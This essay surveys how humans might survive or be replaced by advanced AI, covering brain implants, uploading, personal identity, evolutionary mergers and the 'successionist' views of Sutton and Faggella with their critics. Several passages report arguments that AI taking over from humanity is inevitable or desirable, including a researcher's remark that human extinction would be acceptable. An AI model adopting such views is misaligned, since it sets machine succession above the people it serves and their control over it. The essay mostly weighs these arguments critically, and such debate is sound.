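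Machines that cared about people could therefore survive competition in the long run, if they got through the early period and could defend themselves. They would be safer if they agreed among themselves to protect people and could punish any group that broke the agreement. People could help set up such an agreement while they still had power, but the machines would eventually have to enforce it.

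## Surviving by becoming machines

Treaties and caring machines would both leave humans dependent on something stronger than themselves. Some people hope to avoid this dependence by joining the machines. Émile Torres writes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

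Proposals for "merging" with machines differ in how much of a person would remain. Some people go further and count independent AIs as humanity's descendants.

| Proposal | Body | Memory and personality | Knowledge and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants and close partnership with AI | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Gradual replacement of the brain | Kept, apart from the brain | Kept, if the new parts work like the old ones | Kept |
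| Upload | Lost | Kept in a copy | Kept in a copy |
| Independent AI as descendants | Lost | Lost | Some knowledge, and perhaps some values |

Only the first clearly counts as coexistence. Someone with an electronic brain in a living body is a borderline case, since they could still have ordinary children.

### Implants and partnership

Musk has said he created his brain-implant company, Neuralink, to help humanity merge with AI, according to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. In the first patient, most of the threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of place within weeks, though new software restored his control of a computer cursor.

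Other implants can turn attempted speech into words. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with severe paralysis could talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with over 97% of the words correct. That is much slower than ordinary conversation, but a large gain for someone who can no longer speak clearly. None of these devices stores memories or makes anyone more intelligent.

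More electrodes might not help people keep up with AI. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, however much their senses take in. If so, a faster connection would make little difference, because the brain itself is the bottleneck.

The human in a human-machine partnership could also become unnecessary. In 2005 two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. An implant also neither slows ageing nor removes the body's need for air and food, so it would not help anyone outlast the Sun.

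### How far away uploading is

An upload would escape those limits. Torres says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that uploads might someday help humanity go beyond its physical limitations, though Amodei also sees risks.

The first step would be to map the brain's wiring. In 2024 the FlyWire project finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Software traced most of the wiring, but correcting it still took an estimated 33 person-years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. At the same rate per neuron, correcting its map would take about 20 million person-years, although better AI could remove most of that work.

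Mapping a whole human brain would also produce an enormous amount of data. Researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in 2024, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is over a million times larger, so its images would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. Nobody has mapped the entire brain of any mammal in this much detail.

A wiring map is also not enough to reproduce a mind. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from the fly map that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But the model gave every neuron the same electrical properties, and it could not learn. An upload would have to capture how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience, because most memories are probably stored in the connections.

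Some people plan to have their brains preserved so that someone can digitise them later. Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that aims to preserve brains for this purpose. The procedure would kill a living patient, and nobody yet knows how to recover a memory from a preserved brain.

### Whether the copy is the same person

Even a perfect upload might not let the original person survive. Suppose a scanner reads Anna's brain without harming her, and a computer starts running the copy. The copy remembers Anna's childhood and feels sure that it is Anna. But Anna is still alive, and if she died that evening, it is hard to see how the copy would let her survive. Destroying her brain during the scan would leave only the copy, but it would not obviously make the copy Anna.

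Exact copying makes the problem worse. If a company ran two copies, both would have an equal claim to be Anna. They could not both be her, because that would make them the same person as each other, and they would have different experiences from the first minute.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone continues your memories, character and plans, whether or not that someone is strictly you. By this standard, uploading could be about as good as living on. Other philosophers, called animalists, hold that a person is a living human organism. On their view, someone who is uploaded dies with their body, and the upload is a very good imitation.

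Gradual replacement is meant to avoid this choice. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaced a conscious patient's brain a little at a time, checking at each stage that the patient noticed no difference. There would never be two Annas at once, or a moment at which she ceased to exist. Something similar already happens naturally, since most neurons last a lifetime but the body keeps replacing their molecules.

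Gradual replacement is reassuring, but it may only hide the problem. If the surgeon kept all the old neurons and put them back together, there would be two Annas, and the one with the original brain would have a strong claim to be the real one. Replacing every neuron over ten years would also mean replacing about 270 a second, and if that preserves Anna, it is hard to explain why doing the same work in an hour would kill her. Parfit's followers can accept both the slow and the fast procedure, and animalists can reject both, at least once no living brain is left. The slow version therefore mainly helps people who think survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness.

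### What happened to the mitochondria

Humans and AI might also merge without anybody planning it, as two kinds of microbe began to do roughly two billion years ago. Their merger eventually produced the complex cells of animals and plants. One microbe, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes, compared with thousands in a typical free-living bacterium.

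In what biologists call a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger individual, and natural selection starts to act on the whole. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) asks whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to another such transition.

Selection could act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs met Lewontin's three conditions. Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this would take little. Children already inherit their parents' genes, so society would only have to copy the algorithms on the parents' devices to their children's devices.

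In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares this with two other routes. In one, large AI systems that never reproduce change people's living conditions so that those who fit in with the systems do better. This could prepare the way for a transition but would not complete it, because the human–AI combination would not reproduce as a unit. In the other, AIs copy themselves and evolve independently, then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did with each other.

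Inheritance through families would be slow. If pairs with one kind of AI raised 5% more children than the rest, they would take about 14 generations, or over 400 years, to double their numbers relative to everyone else. AI models now change within months, so a child's AI might have little in common with its parents'.

Companies could change much faster. Rainey suggests a company might store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system that could be copied into new companies, which would recruit their own staff. Competition would favour the combinations that spread best, and people would probably keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines. This seems the most plausible of his examples, because it requires no change in how people have children. It also resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

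In every known transition, the parts have lost much of their independence. Cells in a body, for example, cannot reproduce freely. Rainey points out that starting the process would not put humans in charge of the result, because selection would favour whichever part was best at coordinating the whole. Humans could end up essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are in cells.

Mitochondria are a success if survival is the only standard, since nearly every animal and plant cell depends on them. But they have no control, and they survive only as long as the cell needs them. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut, had lost its mitochondria completely. It gets its energy in other ways, and it had picked up bacterial genes that did the mitochondria's one remaining essential job.

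Rainey calls his analysis speculative. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's release on the 2025 article, stresses that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. Unlike bacteria, people can discuss the terms of their partnership. A shared evolutionary fate would not by itself create a shared mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats whether a shared mind would form as a separate question, which depends on how the combination is organised. A person could therefore be part of a larger individual without sharing its thoughts or living on in its memory.

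### Sutton and Faggella on succession

Some people would be content for AI to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, and that researchers will discover how intelligence works and then build minds far beyond the human level. Over time, he expects the most intelligent beings, whether AIs or enhanced humans, to gain the most resources and power. Like Moravec, he thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

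The last step in his argument is the weakest. Intelligence helps in gaining power, but the most intelligent people do not run the world, and machines that cared about humans might use their power to protect them. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that AI taking over from humanity could be good. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take over. Vox reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asks whether people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he says such an AI must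 be conscious and able to keep developing new powers.

Another person at the symposium, a researcher from a large AI company, told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This is a weaker form of survival, in which human ideas last but no people do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a milder answer on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. He described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation rather than a single being, with AI tools that might help people think more clearly. Humans could be part of that civilisation.

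### The critics of 2026

Samuel's main objection is that things are valuable only to someone, not to the universe, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who ranks species on a cosmic scale and concludes that the lower one should be replaced. But it does not show that people matter more than machines, because a conscious machine could also be valuable to itself. People have always changed themselves, so Samuel also rejects the idea that humanity should stay exactly as it is, and calls for a new humanism to help people decide which changes to accept.

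David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that he once believed in machines replacing people. He still expects machines to surpass people at almost everything that matters, but denies that this gives them a right to take over. He also thinks many people would use advanced technology to become healthier and more beautiful humans instead of giving up the human form.

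Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, rejects succession for a different reason. He argues that people can understand the consequences of their actions because their nervous systems let them feel pain, joy and love, and that no one can manufacture or simulate such a system. If true, this would also rule out uploads, but defenders of machine minds dispute it.

Torres thinks most of this debate is too narrow. Torres complains that articles about successionists, such as Samuel's and one the statistician Olle Häggström wrote in 2026, could make readers think that only people who want independent AIs to take over would end the species. Many people in Silicon Valley reject that kind of takeover but want to become digital beings themselves. If everyone became digital, *Homo sapiens* would also go extinct.

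This charge is correct if everyone merges. But if a tenth of each generation uploaded before having children, the rest could keep the population steady by having about 2.3 children per woman instead of 2.1. Uploading would end the species only if nearly everyone chose it, or if those who refused could not survive beside those who uploaded.

Torres expects the second outcome and calls long-term coexistence totally implausible, because posthumans would run the world and ordinary people would be useless to them while still using up resources that posthumans wanted. That is too strong. Being useless would doom people only if posthumans cared about nothing except usefulness, and sparing the Earth would eventually require posthumans to give up very little. Posthumans who had once been people might also care more about their human relatives than an independent AI would. The early period would still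 be dangerous, as it would be with any powerful machines.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such views may spread whether or not they are true. The risks of AI are painful to think about, and believing that our replacement is heroic, desirable or inevitable is comforting. This explanation is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

### Why consciousness matters

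Faggella's case depends on the successors being conscious. If they felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with science, music and enormous cities, but nobody would be there to enjoy any of it. Humanity would not live on through them, even if they preserved every book and every stated value.

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Dyson assumed that only a mind's organisation matters, and David Chalmers used gradual replacement to defend a similar view in 1995. If Anna's experience faded as electronic parts replaced her neurons, she would still behave normally, and at some stage she would see only faint colours while sincerely insisting they were bright. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. But people with a rare kind of brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, so mistakes this large are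 at least possible.

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch take the opposite view. In their theory, consciousness depends on the hardware's physical pattern of cause and effect, and ordinary computer chips have almost none of the right kind. An exact simulation of Anna's brain would then talk like her but feel nothing. Asking it whether it was conscious would not settle the question, because it would give the same answers whether it was or not. Today's AI models are even harder to judge, since they learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

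Consciousness alone would not make machines good successors. Successors that suffered for billions of years would be worse than none, and happy ones might not care about anything people have ever valued. Even a happy successor would not replace a particular person for those who loved them.

Even someone who agrees with Faggella has a strong reason to wait. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a delay of 1,000 years would lose only about one part in ten million of what successors could reach. If research during that time lowered the chance of handing everything to unconscious machines by one percentage point, the expected gain would be about 100,000 times the loss. This estimate excludes the chance that some other disaster would end civilisation during the wait. The delay would be worthwhile only if that chance were below 1%.
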